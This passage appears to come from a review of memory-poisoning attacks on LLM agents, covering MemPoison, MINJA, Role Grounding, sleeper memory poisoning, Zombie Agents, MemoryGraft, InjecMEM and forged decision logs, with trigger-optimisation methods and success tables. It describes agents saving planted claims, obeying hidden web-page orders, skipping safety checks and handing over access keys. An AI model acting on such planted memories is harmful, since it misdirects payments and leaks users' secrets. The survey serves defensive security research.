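| Salience-driven compaction poisoning | 45.10% | 85.17% |
| Policy-conformant fact injection | 8.33% | 64.50% |
| False precedent insertion | 31.67% | 73.33% |
| Skill-procedure insertion | Not applicable | 58.33% |

OpenClaw saved few of the false facts, while HERMES saved nearly two-thirds of them. Dash and colleagues attribute the difference to HERMES's more permissive saving policy. The model and the hostile documents were the same for both agents, so the agents' design probably accounts for most of the gap. A permissive policy also lets an agent draw on more experience in long tasks.

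On HERMES, plain false facts entered memory more often than explicit commands to remember something. Invented records of successful jobs also entered memory more often than explicit commands, on both HERMES and OpenClaw. The researchers conclude that OpenClaw is more vulnerable to attacks with obvious wording, but this is true only on average.

For e-mails, chat messages and web pages, the researchers put the hostile text in a labelled block and told the agent to treat it as untrusted. This may have lowered these rates, since agents in everyday use may get no such warning. The results come from a single model, and other models behave very differently on HERMES.

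### Why extraction breaks older triggers

An attacker who plants a false fact has little control over when the agent will recall it. A trigger in a later query, as in AgentPoison, gives more control. *MemPoison* examines whether triggers still work against an agent with selective memory when the attacker can only talk to the agent or supply text for it to read. A selective memory extracts and rewrites parts of an interaction instead of storing it word for word.

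Suppose an attacker gives the shop's agent an odd three-word phrase followed by a false account number. The memory system may drop the phrase because it has nothing to do with the account. It may store the phrase and the number as two separate facts, so a later query containing the phrase retrieves an entry without the number. Or it may keep both in one entry but reword the phrase, so the entry no longer closely matches the query.

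MINJA has a similar weakness because its planted records contain long chains of reasoning. Extraction can discard some of the steps or scatter them across several entries, and a later search may not retrieve them all.

### A trigger that looks like a name

The attack in *MemPoison* starts with a sentence in which the trigger and the payload depend on each other. For the shop, the trigger could be the invented name of a supplier's branch office, and the sentence would present the false account as that branch's. The memory system can't drop the name without changing the fact, and the sentence has no natural place to split. The researchers used GPT-4 to write these linking sentences.

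The trigger looks like a name because models tend to copy names unchanged when they rewrite a text. An algorithm chooses the trigger's tokens using three measures called losses, which are lower for better triggers. It calculates them by linking a candidate trigger to each of B ordinary texts and examining the results.

The entity loss measures how much the trigger looks like a name:

entity loss = average of −log p

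Here p is the probability that a name-recognition model assigns to a trigger token being part of a name of the chosen type, such as a place. The average covers every token of the trigger in all B texts. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.9 contributes 0.11 to the average, and a probability of 0.1 contributes 2.30. A low loss means the model tends to classify the trigger as a name of that type in many different contexts.

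The concentration loss measures how widely the texts containing the trigger are spread out:

concentration loss = (|e₁ − μ|² + |e₂ − μ|² + … + |e_B − μ|²)/B

Each e is the embedding of one text, and μ is the average of those embeddings. For two texts at (1, 0) and (0, 1), the average is (0.5, 0.5) and the loss is 0.5. If the trigger moves them to (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8), the loss falls to 0.02. A low loss means that a query with the trigger will have an embedding close to the planted memory's, whatever else is in the query.

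The isolation loss keeps this cluster away from ordinary memories:

isolation loss = average of max(0, δ − |eᵢ − cₙ|)

The algorithm first groups ordinary memories into N clusters with centres c₁ to c_N. With a safety margin δ of 1, a text at a distance of 0.4 from a centre contributes 0.6 to the loss, while one at 1.2 contributes nothing. A low loss makes ordinary queries less likely to retrieve the planted memory, and queries with the trigger less likely to retrieve ordinary ones.

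*AgentPoison* pursues the last two aims with its compactness and uniqueness terms. *MemPoison* mainly adds the linking sentence and the entity loss, which help the trigger get through extraction.

The search for a trigger starts with a plausible name suggested by GPT-4. For each token in turn, the algorithm uses the entity loss to shortlist replacements that keep the trigger looking like a name. It then picks the replacement with the lowest weighted sum of the concentration and isolation losses. The attacker can run the whole search on their own computer with a freely available embedding model.

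The attacker could give the finished sentence to an assistant that a team shares, or hide it in a page or e-mail that someone's agent will read. The trigger also has to appear in a later query. The attacker could hide it in another document that the user asks about, make it a phrase the user is likely to type, or type it themselves if they share the assistant.

### How often one planted entry worked

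The researchers tested the attack on a personal assistant, a medical adviser and a financial analyst. Each agent had 2,000 ordinary memories and received one planted entry in a single turn of conversation. The researchers then asked each agent 100 test questions containing the trigger. The table shows end-to-end success for the personal assistant, meaning the share of these questions that it answered as the attacker wanted:

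| Attack | Word-for-word storage | A-Mem | LangMem | Mem0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentPoison | 72% | 31% | 2% | 2% |
| MINJA | 45% | 26% | 3% | 3% |
| MemPoison's trigger, no linking sentence | 91% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| MemPoison | 99% | 89% | 83% | 95% |

For this comparison, the researchers adapted AgentPoison to enter through conversation. It lost nearly all its effect on LangMem and Mem0, while MemPoison remained almost as effective. On the medical and financial agents, MemPoison succeeded on 77% to 94% of questions across the three selective systems, even though the researchers had tuned its trigger only on personal-assistant data. Accuracy on ordinary questions never fell by more than four percentage points, so a user would have little reason to notice the attack.

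When the researchers submitted the false claim without a trigger, the three selective systems stored it in 87% to 100% of attempts. But it never ranked first for any of the test questions, presumably because nothing connected it to them. When they simply placed the trigger next to the claim, Mem0 stored both in half of the attempts, yet the planted memory still never ranked first, as one would expect if Mem0 had split the text into two facts.

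The A-Mem results are harder to explain. A-Mem as published keeps the original text of every interaction, so it should have stored the trigger and payload nearly every time. *MemPoison* reports a successful write in only 18% of attempts with the two side by side. The researchers may have checked the generated description instead of the original text, but the paper doesn't specify.

Even in a larger store with 7,000 ordinary memories, the planted memory ranked first for more than 95% of queries containing the trigger. It also mostly survived later consolidation. A paraphrasing step and filters for unnatural text only partly stopped the attack.

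The Mem0 tests used its original two-pass design and searched by embeddings alone. The researchers acknowledge that a search combining embeddings with keywords, like Mem0's current one, might weaken the attack. But a keyword search can easily match an unusual name that appears in both the query and the planted memory, so the combined search might not help.

### What each part of the attack contributed

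The researchers removed one part of MemPoison at a time and repeated the Mem0 tests. In this table, the first two columns of results are for the personal assistant, and the last three show end-to-end success for each agent:

| Version | Trigger and payload stored | Ranked first | Personal | Medical | Financial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete attack | 98% | 98% | 95% | 94% | 91% |
| No linking sentence | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
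| No entity loss | 88% | 72% | 68% | 36% | 62% |
| No concentration loss | 96% | 56% | 54% | 30% | 21% |
| No isolation loss | 98% | 78% | 75% | 62% | 32% |

Without the linking sentence, the attack failed on every agent, even though the trigger was the same. Removing the entity loss lowered write success by ten percentage points on the personal assistant and also hurt retrieval, because the memory system was more likely to reword the trigger. Removing the concentration or isolation loss hardly affected what Mem0 stored, but the planted memory ranked first much less often.

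Three-token triggers worked best. A single token was easy to store but had too little influence on search results, while the memory system more often paraphrased or shortened triggers of four or five tokens. Triggers that looked like names of places, people or organisations all worked better than triggers that didn't look like names, which the memory system tended to treat as loosely connected words and reword, for example by adding a conjunction.

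### Why some embedding models are easier targets

An attacker often doesn't know which embedding model an agent uses. The researchers tuned triggers on one model and tested them on agents that used another, covering eight models in all. Many of the triggers still worked, but aMPNet was harder to attack than the other models.

To investigate why triggers transferred better to some models than others, the researchers measured the similarity of 5,000 random pairs of texts under each model. E5, ANCE and Arctic gave high similarities even to unrelated texts, a sign that their embedding spaces are anisotropic, with texts crowded together. MiniLM and aMPNet spread texts out more evenly. In general, the more anisotropic a model was, the more often a trigger tuned on another model made the planted memory rank first.

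Ben-Tov and Sharif found the same relationship in their attacks on document retrieval. *MemPoison* suggests that crowded spaces contain more hubs, which makes it easier to gather all the texts with the trigger into one tight cluster. But this correlation, too, comes from only a few models, whose training also differed.

### Preferences credited to the wrong user

The shop owner's agent might also save something true about the wrong person. *Is it my preference?* (Bu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes the Role Grounding attack, which exploits this mistake on a social platform where AI agents read one another's posts to pick up useful experience.

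The attacker's agent publishes a post that recommends a tool and quotes a conversation in which the agent's owner says they prefer it. The post identifies its publisher and whose conversation it quotes, and it contains no request to save anything. But "user" in the quoted conversation means the attacker, while an agent reading the post normally uses that word for its own user. The shop's agent could read that another shop's owner prefers a certain payment service and save this as its own owner's preference.

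Bu and colleagues tested the attack on five memory systems, including A-Mem, LangMem and Mem0, with six models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and OpenAI. Each agent first read the posts and then handled 500 requests about jobs, housing, shopping, research papers and the weather. It could choose from about ten similar tools, so random choice would have picked the attacker's tool about 10% of the time. On average, agents chose it for 92.37% of requests. That average covers all 500 requests, including those for which the agent recalled a correctly credited entry or no entry at all.

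A second version of the attack tries to obtain private information. The planted text also quotes the owner as preferring more accurate results, and the attacker describes the tool as giving them when it receives a sensitive detail, such as an access key. On average, agents both chose the tool and handed over the detail for 69.57% of requests.

To find out where things went wrong, the researchers examined the stored entries that contained the attacker's preference. They checked whether each entry credited the preference to the right person and whether it mentioned the attacker's agent:

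| How the entry credited the preference | Mem0 | A-Mem | Hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the agent's own user, with no mention of the attacker's agent | 78.1% | 75.7% | 99.0% |
| To the agent's own user, but mentioning the attacker's agent | 3.6% | 15.8% | 0% |
| To the attacker's agent or its owner | 18.3% | 8.6% | 1.0% |

These errors strongly affected which tool agents chose later. When agents recalled an entry of the kind in the first row, they chose the attacker's tool in 93% to 96% of cases. When the entry correctly credited the preference to a stranger, they chose it in 8% to 9% of cases, which is close to chance.

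A memory system might correctly identify whose preference it is saving but leave that detail out of the entry. To test this, Bu and colleagues added an attribution probe to the instructions for writing memories, which told the system to label each entry as concerning either its own user or someone else. Mem0 labelled 92.4% of the attacker's entries as its own user's, and A-Mem and Hindsight labelled all of them that way. This suggests that the systems misidentified whom the quotation was about, rather than just leaving it out. The labels may exaggerate the problem, though, because 8.6% of A-Mem's stored entries in the earlier test clearly credited the attacker's side.

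The attack works only if the post doesn't tie the preference too directly to its publisher. On Mem0, the share of correctly credited entries rose from 18% to 92% when the attacker's agent stated the preference as its own, and to 95% when the post mentioned the preference of the agent's owner without quoting a conversation. But when the post presented the owner's preference in a task brief, a feedback report or a reposted note instead of a quoted conversation, agents still chose the attacker's tool for 51% to 100% of requests, depending on the format and the memory system.

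A final test also points to the loss of attribution as the main cause. Before each memory update, the researchers added a reminder that "user" in the post referred to the publisher's own user. With one DeepSeek model, the average rate of agents choosing the attacker's tool fell from 94% to 32%. On Mem0 and MemOS, the rate was still above 50%, so a clear statement about who was speaking didn't always get into the memory.

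### False memories about the user

Attackers can exploit attribution more directly by making up a fact about the user. In sleeper memory poisoning, studied by Pulipaka and colleagues, the attacker hides text in a document that the user shares with an assistant. The text is a reusable template of instructions designed to make the assistant save whatever false claim the attacker inserts, such as that the user prefers a certain brand, holds a political view or wants the assistant to handle files in a certain way. Unlike the Role Grounding posts, this material is false and relies partly on the assistant following instructions.

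The researchers used language models to develop the template. One model proposed a version, and the researchers tried it on a test assistant. A second model reviewed the failures, noting for example that the assistant had ignored the text or hadn't treated the claim as relevant to the user. The first model used this feedback to write a new version. About 200 rounds produced 30 strong candidates, and the researchers chose the one that worked best on two Claude models.

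They also had a model reword some claims to make the assistant more likely to recall them. It proposed up to 100 versions of each claim and kept the one closest in meaning, on average, to the questions the user might ask later. A second model rejected versions that changed the claim.

The main test used 500 documents paired with claims about the user's preferences, beliefs or personal details, and 200 paired with claims meant to change how an agent carries out tasks. In one arrangement, the assistant decided what to save. In the other, a separate model called a memory manager made that decision after each exchange. The table shows write success:

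| Assistant | Preferences and beliefs, assistant saves | Preferences and beliefs, manager saves | Agent tasks, assistant saves | Agent tasks, manager saves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 80.4% | 97.0% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 75.0% | 91.5% | 46.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 13.6% | 6.5% | 5.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 54.2% | 67.0% | 59.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 78.8% | 81.0% | 65.0% |
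| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 86.4% | 88.5% | 82.5% |

The highest rate was 99.8%, with GPT-5.5 saving the planted claim from 499 of 500 documents that used the template. This rate applies only to the easier kind of claim and to an assistant that manages its own memory. Under the same conditions, GPT-5.5 saved the claim only 4.2% of the time when an earlier attack disguised it as a user review.

Managers saved fewer claims because they read only the user's question and the assistant's answer, not the document. A planted claim could reach memory only if the assistant repeated it in some form. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most resistant assistant in both arrangements. When it saved nothing, it openly refused or identified the text as untrusted in 42% of cases. GPT-5.5 did so in 0.4%, and usually answered the question and ignored the planted text.

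The later stages, recall and action, are measured against different totals. On questions related to the planted claim, assistants recalled 90% to 98% of the claims already in memory. In related agent tasks, they acted on 60% to 89% of the claims they had recalled. The conference abstract by Pulipaka and colleagues describes the 60% to 89% as a share of successful writes, but the results count only sessions in which the memory was in the assistant's context. Some models had saved too few claims during the attack to test these stages, so the researchers also used claims they had directly asked the models to save.

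Pulipaka and colleagues also tried the attack by hand on three public websites. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the planted claim in 24 of 25 cases, and Kimi in 22. The researchers drew these cases from attacks that had already succeeded in the main test, so the results show that the attack can work on real products but don't measure how often it would.

Bu and colleagues compared the sleeper attack with their own Role Grounding attack. On average, the sleeper attack led agents to choose the attacker's tool for 69% of requests, compared with 92% for Role Grounding. The gap was largest on A-Mem, where the sleeper attack reached at most 29% with any model.

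### When the model also decides what to save

*MemPoison* contains a striking result about Claude Opus 4.6. In one test, a separate memory system chose what to save, and Claude only answered questions using the memories it received. The attack succeeded end to end on 88% of questions. In another test, Claude ran HERMES, where the same model both answers questions and decides what to save. There the attack succeeded in only 12% of cases. Three other models also appeared in both tests:

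| Model | Stored by separate system | End-to-end success | Stored in HERMES | End-to-end success in HERMES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92% | 88% | 20% | 12% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94% | 85% | 83% | 71% |
| Qwen3-max | 97% | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 94% | 87% | 100% | 100% |

Attack success rose to 100% with two of the models in HERMES, so Claude's improvement there wasn't simply because HERMES was harder to attack. Most of the improvement came from Claude saving less, as write success fell from 92% to 20%. Claude also acted on a smaller share of what was in memory, about 60% in HERMES compared with about 96% in the other test.

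The researchers suggest that Claude's safety training helps it recognise malicious material when it decides what to save, but helps less when it answers from saved memories. The comparison can't establish this, because the two setups differ in other ways. HERMES loads its memory at the start of each session instead of searching for relevant entries, and it has its own system prompt. The HERMES test also presented harmful medical advice as the user's own preference, so Claude may have objected to the advice itself rather than to the attempt to plant it.

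Pulipaka and colleagues gave the same conversations, which six assistants had produced about 70 documents, to five memory managers, the models that decide what to save. The managers saved the attacker's claim in 24% to 64% of cases. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest rate, often because it saved nothing at all, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the highest. Because the conversations were identical, these differences came from the choice of memory manager.

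The researchers conclude that the choice of manager mattered more than the choice of assistant, but their results support this only without Claude Sonnet 4.6. Averaged over the five managers, write success was 11% for conversations with Sonnet and 29% to 57% for conversations with the other assistants. Sonnet resisted the attack because its answers seldom repeated the planted claim, which left the managers little to save.

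This seems to conflict with the explanation in *MemPoison*, but the two studies gave Claude different material to read. Sonnet was reading the hostile document when it resisted, whereas Opus was answering from entries already in memory. Sonnet saved only 6.5% of planted claims from documents, but when Pulipaka and colleagues put such claims directly into its memory, it acted on them in 60% of related agent tasks.

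The software around a model can also affect what it saves. GPT-5.5 saved nearly every planted claim when the researchers imitated how ChatGPT presents documents and memory tools, but fewer when they gave it the setups used for Claude or Gemini. Even in more permissive setups, Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted most of the claims about agent tasks, which suggests that at least some of its resistance comes from its training.

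## How does a planted memory last, and why is it recalled and believed?

Suppose the shop's agent reads a web page claiming that the supplier has changed accounts, and saves the claim as entry D. The owner then asks which account to pay for the March order. With the same invented scores as before, the store now ranks like this:

| Entry | Relevance | Importance | Recency | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
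| D: web page's claim of a new account | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 2.65 |
| A: supplier's account details | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 1.70 |
| B: note on the March delivery | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 1.60 |
| C: taste for short e-mails | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 1.40 |

Top-2 retrieval recalls D and A, and B drops out. D scores well because it concerns the supplier's account, a model would probably rate a change of bank details as important, and the agent saved it recently. The total does not reflect that D came from a stranger's web page.

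D is also likely to keep ranking first. If its recency fell to zero and nothing else changed, it would still total 1.75, just above A. In the formula by Park and colleagues, each recall restarts the decay in a memory's recency. Whenever the owner asks about the supplier's account, the agent recalls D and A together, so their recency becomes equal. D then scores 0.35 more than A because its relevance and importance are higher.

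### Surviving 40 rounds of upkeep

Memory systems keep changing their entries after saving them, which could remove a planted memory or garble it. To test this, the researchers behind *MemPoison* planted an entry, ran up to 40 rounds of ordinary dialogue, and then asked questions containing the trigger. They tested merging, updating and forgetting separately:

| Operation | End-to-end success, 10 rounds | End-to-end success, 40 rounds | Accuracy on ordinary questions, 10 rounds | Accuracy on ordinary questions, 40 rounds |
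|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging | 96% | 92% | 93% | 81% |
| Updating | 96% | 95% | 94% | 92% |
| Forgetting | 95% | 90% | 94% | 86% |

Merging damaged ordinary memories more than it damaged the planted one. The researchers say the summarising model blurred related details and sometimes invented new ones. They think the planted entry survived merging because its trigger and payload formed a single coherent statement. An update was also less likely to overwrite the planted entry because it was far from ordinary entries. An attacker can also word an entry to seem important so that the system keeps it.

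A busy agent might get through forty rounds in only a few days. The paper describes the rounds only as ordinary dialogue, so it is unclear what would happen if the user restated the correct fact, as the shop owner might by retyping the supplier's details.

A planted memory can also keep working as a store fills up. *From Storage to Steering* (2026) studied planted memories that change which tools an agent uses. With one such memory among 100 ordinary records, the attack still succeeded in 91.7% to 100% of cases. Summarising interactions before saving them made the memory harder to plant but did little to weaken it once saved.

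### A planted memory that renews itself

In *Zombie Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) designed a planted memory that makes the agent save it again. The attacker only has to publish a web page that the agent visits during an ordinary task. The page contains hidden orders, including one to keep revisiting it. If the agent saves and obeys that order, it reads the hidden text again on later tasks, and the memory system stores another copy.

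The simplest memory tested was a sliding window, which keeps the most recent text and drops the oldest. An ordinary injected command disappeared once newer text filled the window. The self-renewing command was still there after more than 20 rounds because the agent kept fetching a fresh copy.

The attacker faces a different problem with a store searched by embeddings, which may keep the orders indefinitely but never recall them because later tasks concern other subjects. The researchers therefore placed the same orders inside varied sentences, each close in meaning to a common kind of request. This left about 240 copies in a database of 3,000 entries, compared with about 100 from ordinary injections. When the agent recalled 50 entries for an unrelated task, about 23 were planted.

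This test favoured the attacker, because the agent first went through 300 rounds of tasks designed to lead it to the hostile page. The attack also worked far better when memory kept the raw history. Agents then carried out the attacker's command in about 77% of later rounds, compared with about 12% when they saved written reflections on their sessions and between 3% and 15% when they saved refined lessons.

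Entry D contains no instructions, but the agent's own actions could still reinforce it. If the agent pays the false account and confirms the payment in the chat, Mem0's current version may save that confirmation as a separate fact, with the same weight as something the owner said. The store would then contain two entries naming the false account, and the second would appear to come from the agent's own work.

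### Skills that build up a record of success

A planted step in a skill can become more firmly established each time the skill runs, because HERMES counts a run without errors as validation. Suppose the shop's agent writes a skill for paying suppliers that includes looking up account numbers on the attacker's page. Each payment goes through, so the step appears to work. A later revision of the skill might file receipts by the account number from that page, so removing the planted step would break the filing.

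Dash and colleagues describe this reinforcement but did not measure it over repeated runs. Their benchmark checks behaviour in one follow-up session. HERMES acted on 61.67% of the harmful skills it had saved, or about 36% of all attempts. It acted on 35.45% of the invented records of successful tasks it had saved, or about 26% of attempts. OpenClaw, which recalls memories only when the model calls a search tool, acted on 11.72% of the invented records it had saved, or about 4% of attempts.

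*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar effect in agents that create their own tools. Once a dangerous tool has proved useful, the agent keeps it through later rounds of self-improvement, which the paper calls a capability ratchet. In all 40 attack scenarios, the payload persisted through the process HERMES uses to update itself. Its security scanner blocked only one of 40 attacks on that route.

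### Why a search returns a memory that doesn't fit

An agent may recall a planted memory even when the user asks about something else. In *Hidden in Memory*, the study of sleeper memory poisoning, researchers put each planted memory in a store of 40 to 60 entries and asked questions that had little to do with it. For planted memories about how to carry out tasks, an embedding search returned the planted entry 98% to 99% of the time, even when it retrieved only five entries (k = 5). Five random picks from such a store would include it about 8% to 13% of the time.

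When a language model chose what to recall, the rate was 13% to 19%. The model could reject every entry that didn't fit, whereas top-k retrieval always returned k entries. Planted memories about tasks were still recalled more often than those about preferences and beliefs (3% to 8%). The researchers think this is because the task memories resembled general rules for working. For example, an entry about how to handle files can seem relevant to almost any job.

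Lowering k reduces some of this risk. A different 2026 paper, also called *MemPoison*, varied k against attacks that do harm only when the agent recalls several planted records together. The attacks' success rose most steeply from about k = 2. Accuracy on ordinary tasks was very low without recall but stayed fairly steady from k = 1 upwards, so those agents could have recalled fewer entries with little loss of accuracy. With k = 1, though, the shop's agent would recall only D, and the model would get the false account without the real one.

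### Poisoning a shared memory by asking questions

*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduces MINJA, an attack that needs only an ordinary user's access. The attacker can't edit the memory store or change other users' questions, but the attack works only if all users share one memory. The agents in the study store each question with the reasoning that answered it. For a new question, they recall the three to five records with the most similar questions and use them as examples.

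In one test, the attacker wanted questions about patient A to return patient B's data. The ideal planted record would pair an ordinary question about A with reasoning that leads to B, but the agent was unlikely to produce that reasoning unprompted. The attacker therefore started with a normal question about A and added several sentences claiming that A's data had moved to B's record. The agent reasoned from this claim and stored the exchange.

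The attacker then asks again without one of the added sentences. The agent recalls the earlier exchange as an example, so it needs less prompting to repeat the reasoning. After four or five cuts, the added text is gone, and the agent stores an ordinary-looking question with the redirected reasoning attached. Since the search compares only the questions, another user's question about A is likely to retrieve this record. The reasoning begins with a "bridging step" that links A to B, and the agent can copy this step for any question about A.

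In the results below, write success is the share of the attacker's queries for which the agent produced the reasoning the attacker intended. End-to-end success is the share of other users' later questions that the agent answered with that reasoning.

| Agent and data | Model | Write success | End-to-end success | Change in accuracy on other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health records, MIMIC-III | GPT-4 | 95.6% | 57.0% | −0.7 points |
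| Health records, eICU | GPT-4 | 98.5% | 90.0% | 0 |
| Online shopping | GPT-4 | 96.3% | 77.4% | −1.5 points |
| Online shopping | GPT-4o | 99.3% | 98.9% | −0.7 points |
| General questions | GPT-4 | 100% | 68.9% | −10 points |
| General questions | GPT-4o | 100% | 68.9% | −10 points |

Success rates averaged 98.2% for writing and 76.8% end to end. The write rates were high partly because the health and general-question agents saved every exchange. The shopping agent saved only queries that the user judged successful, but when a record is being planted, that user is the attacker.

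The stores were also small. The health agent began with four records and the others with none, and the attacker's 10 or 15 queries were mixed with only 30 or 50 ordinary ones. When Dong and colleagues raised the number of ordinary queries from 25 to 100, end-to-end success fell from 68.9% to 31.1% on MIMIC-III but stayed above 80% on eICU and in the shopping test. They suggest that MIMIC-III questions are short and similar across patients, so ordinary records are more likely to be recalled instead of planted ones. MINJA was also much less successful in the larger stores that the first *MemPoison* paper used.

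### Reaching a whole topic with one message

MINJA targets questions that mention a particular name or term. *InjecMEM* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) targets a whole topic, such as health, and allows the attacker only one message. The attacker can't see or edit the store and doesn't know how it is searched. But the attack assumes full access to the weights of the language model that writes the agent's answers, which is realistic only for open models.

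The message has two parts. The first, called the anchor, contains the topic's name, common keywords and a long list of things people ask about it. For health, the list covers symptoms and treatments. Like the averaged embedding in corpus poisoning, the anchor is designed to fall in the middle of many possible questions. Its keywords also matter because MemoryOS, the main test system, sorts conversations into topics by both embeddings and keywords.

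The second part is a short string of tokens that makes the model give a chosen answer. The attacker can't predict which memories will surround the message or where in the prompt it will appear. The algorithm therefore inserts each candidate string at several positions in 13 made-up prompts, between about 370 and 1,960 words long, and minimises:

loss = average of −log P(chosen answer | prompt containing the string)

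A low loss means the model is likely to give the chosen answer in many contexts. Three earlier methods, which did not optimise across contexts in this way, never succeeded on MemoryOS. The chosen answer in the tests was a fixed, insulting refusal to help, so success was easy to recognise.

Across 19 topics, MemoryOS recalled the message for 61.4% of first questions on the topic. The rate fell to 42.6% over the first ten questions and 35.4% over the first 50, as more conversations on the topic entered the store. An ordinary paragraph about the topic did nearly as well at first, at 58.1%, but fell to 8.8% over 50 questions. The anchor's main benefit was therefore that MemoryOS kept recalling the message for longer.

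The three InjecMEM rates average 46.5%. Once MemoryOS had recalled the message, the model gave the attacker's chosen answer 76.6% of the time, for an end-to-end rate of 35.6%. On MemGPT, the design Letta grew out of, the end-to-end rate was 18.1%. In a smaller test that filled MemoryOS with real users' conversations, the end-to-end rate was 46.0% for health and 40.7% for finance, counting only the first question after the attack.

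The attack depends on optimising the string for the target model and on the memory system storing it word for word. A string optimised for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model failed completely on the 3-billion and 14-billion versions. Optimising for two sizes together raised success after recall to 36.8% and 64.2% on those versions. A string optimised for Qwen and Mistral still failed on Llama, but joining separate strings for the three models produced one that worked on each. Tian and colleagues designed the attack for systems that keep the original text, and a system that rewrites messages, such as Mem0, would probably discard the string.

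### When copies crowd out other memories

Top-k retrieval returns a fixed number of memories, so near-duplicates of a planted memory can displace one the agent needs. In the shop example, a second copy of D with a total of 2.60 would displace A, and the model would receive two copies of the false account without the real one.

A larger k makes this harder but not impossible. Suppose the agent recalls ten entries, and the owner has saved a rule to confirm every change of bank details by phone. If the rule ranked fifth before the attack, six higher-scoring copies of D would move it to eleventh place, so the agent would no longer recall it. The rule would still be in the store, so someone checking there might think the agent was following it.

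In *Zombie Agents*, planted copies made up less than a tenth of the stored entries but nearly half of the 50 recalled. In the MINJA tests on general questions, only about 3.2 of the five recalled examples were ordinary. Dong and colleagues think this explains the ten-point drop in accuracy, because the drop shrank when more examples were recalled.

*MemPoison* also tested MINJA, in a store of 8,000 ordinary memories. Accuracy on ordinary questions fell from about 50% with one planted record to below 20% with four. Some of that loss may come from the false content itself, not from the missing ordinary memories. In another test with five planted records, the older attacks were most successful when k, the number of entries recalled, was about 5. At higher values, the additional entries were all ordinary, and success fell. *MemPoison*'s own attack always succeeded, whatever the value of k.

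None of these experiments measured whether planted copies displaced a safety rule, so that risk is still only proposed, though it follows from how top-k retrieval works. A system such as Memora, which merges entries on the same subject, might combine plain duplicates into one. It would be less likely to merge copies written to seem to be about different subjects, as in *Zombie Agents*.

### Records of success that never happened

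A recalled memory can affect the agent only if the model relies on it. Dash and colleagues point out that recalled entries become part of the agent's internal context, and that current systems have no robust way to track where they came from. The agent can therefore treat a recalled claim as established, even if it might have rejected the same claim on a web page.

One of the defences tested by Yang, He and colleagues shows how this can happen. The prompt placed the current web page between two marks and told the agent never to obey instructions between them. Recalled memories came after the closing mark, even if they had come from a web page. The attack still succeeded more than 60% of the time with this defence and with two others.

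Agents that learn from experience store past successes so they can repeat them, which gives them another reason to trust their memories. Srivastava and He (2025), in *MemoryGraft*, exploited this by planting false records of success. The attacker supplies a document, such as a software project's README file, that contains a block of code. Running the code creates a memory store that mixes ordinary task records with harmful ones. The harmful records describe familiar jobs but include unsafe steps, such as skipping checks or uploading results elsewhere, and label those steps as validated.

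The attack has no trigger; a later task of a similar kind is enough to retrieve the harmful records, and the agent may then copy their steps. The target, a data-analysis agent in the MetaGPT framework running GPT-4o, searches once by keywords and once by embeddings and recalls the top results of both, so a planted record has to rank high in only one search. Thornton's search instead added the keyword and embedding scores together, which made it harder for texts that matched only by embedding to rank high.

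Srivastava and He found that a small number of planted records made up a large share of the experiences an agent recalled for ordinary tasks. But the attack depends on the agent being permissive enough to run code from a stranger's document. Running that code gives the attacker nearly direct access to the agent's memory, so the agent never decides whether the harmful records are worth saving.

### Checks that the agent thinks it has already made

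In *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own*, Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026) forged entries in a different kind of record, the logs of decisions and reasoning that some agents keep to avoid repeating work. The forged entries state that a safety check is already complete. For the shop, an entry might state that an earlier payment run had confirmed who owns the new account. The entry doesn't tell the agent to skip the check, but if the agent believes the entry, it has no reason to check again.

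The attacker first writes three entries in the style of the agent's own log, then adds ten more, each citing the earlier entries as precedent and reporting a longer history of trouble-free runs. The entries support one another, although the attacker wrote them all. They also take up more of the search results, and a defence that looks for unusual entries may accept them because they have become the majority.

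The researchers ran 50 trials in each setting. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent acted safely with a clean memory and then, with the forged one, did what the attacker wanted. An agent that imported health records skipped validation in every trial, whether it ran on GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o or Llama 3.3 70B. With GPT-4o-mini, the attack succeeded in 52% of trials on a question-answering agent and 48% on a shopping agent.

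Karamchandani and colleagues attribute the lower rates to competing evidence. The question-answering agent could see two relevant passages, and the shopping agent could compare three products. The health agent had to choose whether to validate the data and had no evidence that contradicted the log. The clean runs used an empty memory, so in the attacked runs the forged entries may also have had few ordinary entries to compete with.

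The attack requires write access to the agent's memory, for example through a compromised plugin or a shared store. The forged entries carried labels naming the agent as their source and marking them as verified, so a simple check of those labels accepted them. The researchers built a filter that caught most of the forgeries but offered little protection once an attacker reworded them.

Competing evidence might protect the shop's agent less than it protected the shopping agent. Top-2 retrieval returns both the real account and the false one, but the two entries don't contradict each other because, according to D, the supplier has changed accounts. A model that treats both entries as true would pay the new account.

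## How often do these attacks work from start to finish?

Published success rates for attacks on agent memory range from under 10% to over 95%, partly because researchers measure different things. The 98.2% reported for MINJA is how often the attack got text saved to memory, not how often it worked from start to finish. At the low end, OpenClaw saved only 8.33% of the false facts in the benchmark by Dash and colleagues and acted on even fewer. Rates also depend on which attempts researchers include, how many other memories the agent could retrieve instead of the planted one, and how much access the attacker has.

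### How three stage rates combine

Suppose a criminal sends the false bank notice to 100 shops that use agents. Sixty agents save the false account number. When the owners ask which account to pay, 30 of those 60 agents recall it, and 12 of those 30 pay the wrong account. The stage rates are 60%, 50% and 40%:

end-to-end success = 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.12

The rates can be multiplied because each one covers only the agents that got through the previous stage. If a researcher instead reported that 30% of all 100 agents recalled the number, that figure would already count the 40 agents that never saved it as failures. Using 30% in place of 50% would count those failures twice and give an overall success rate of 7.2%.

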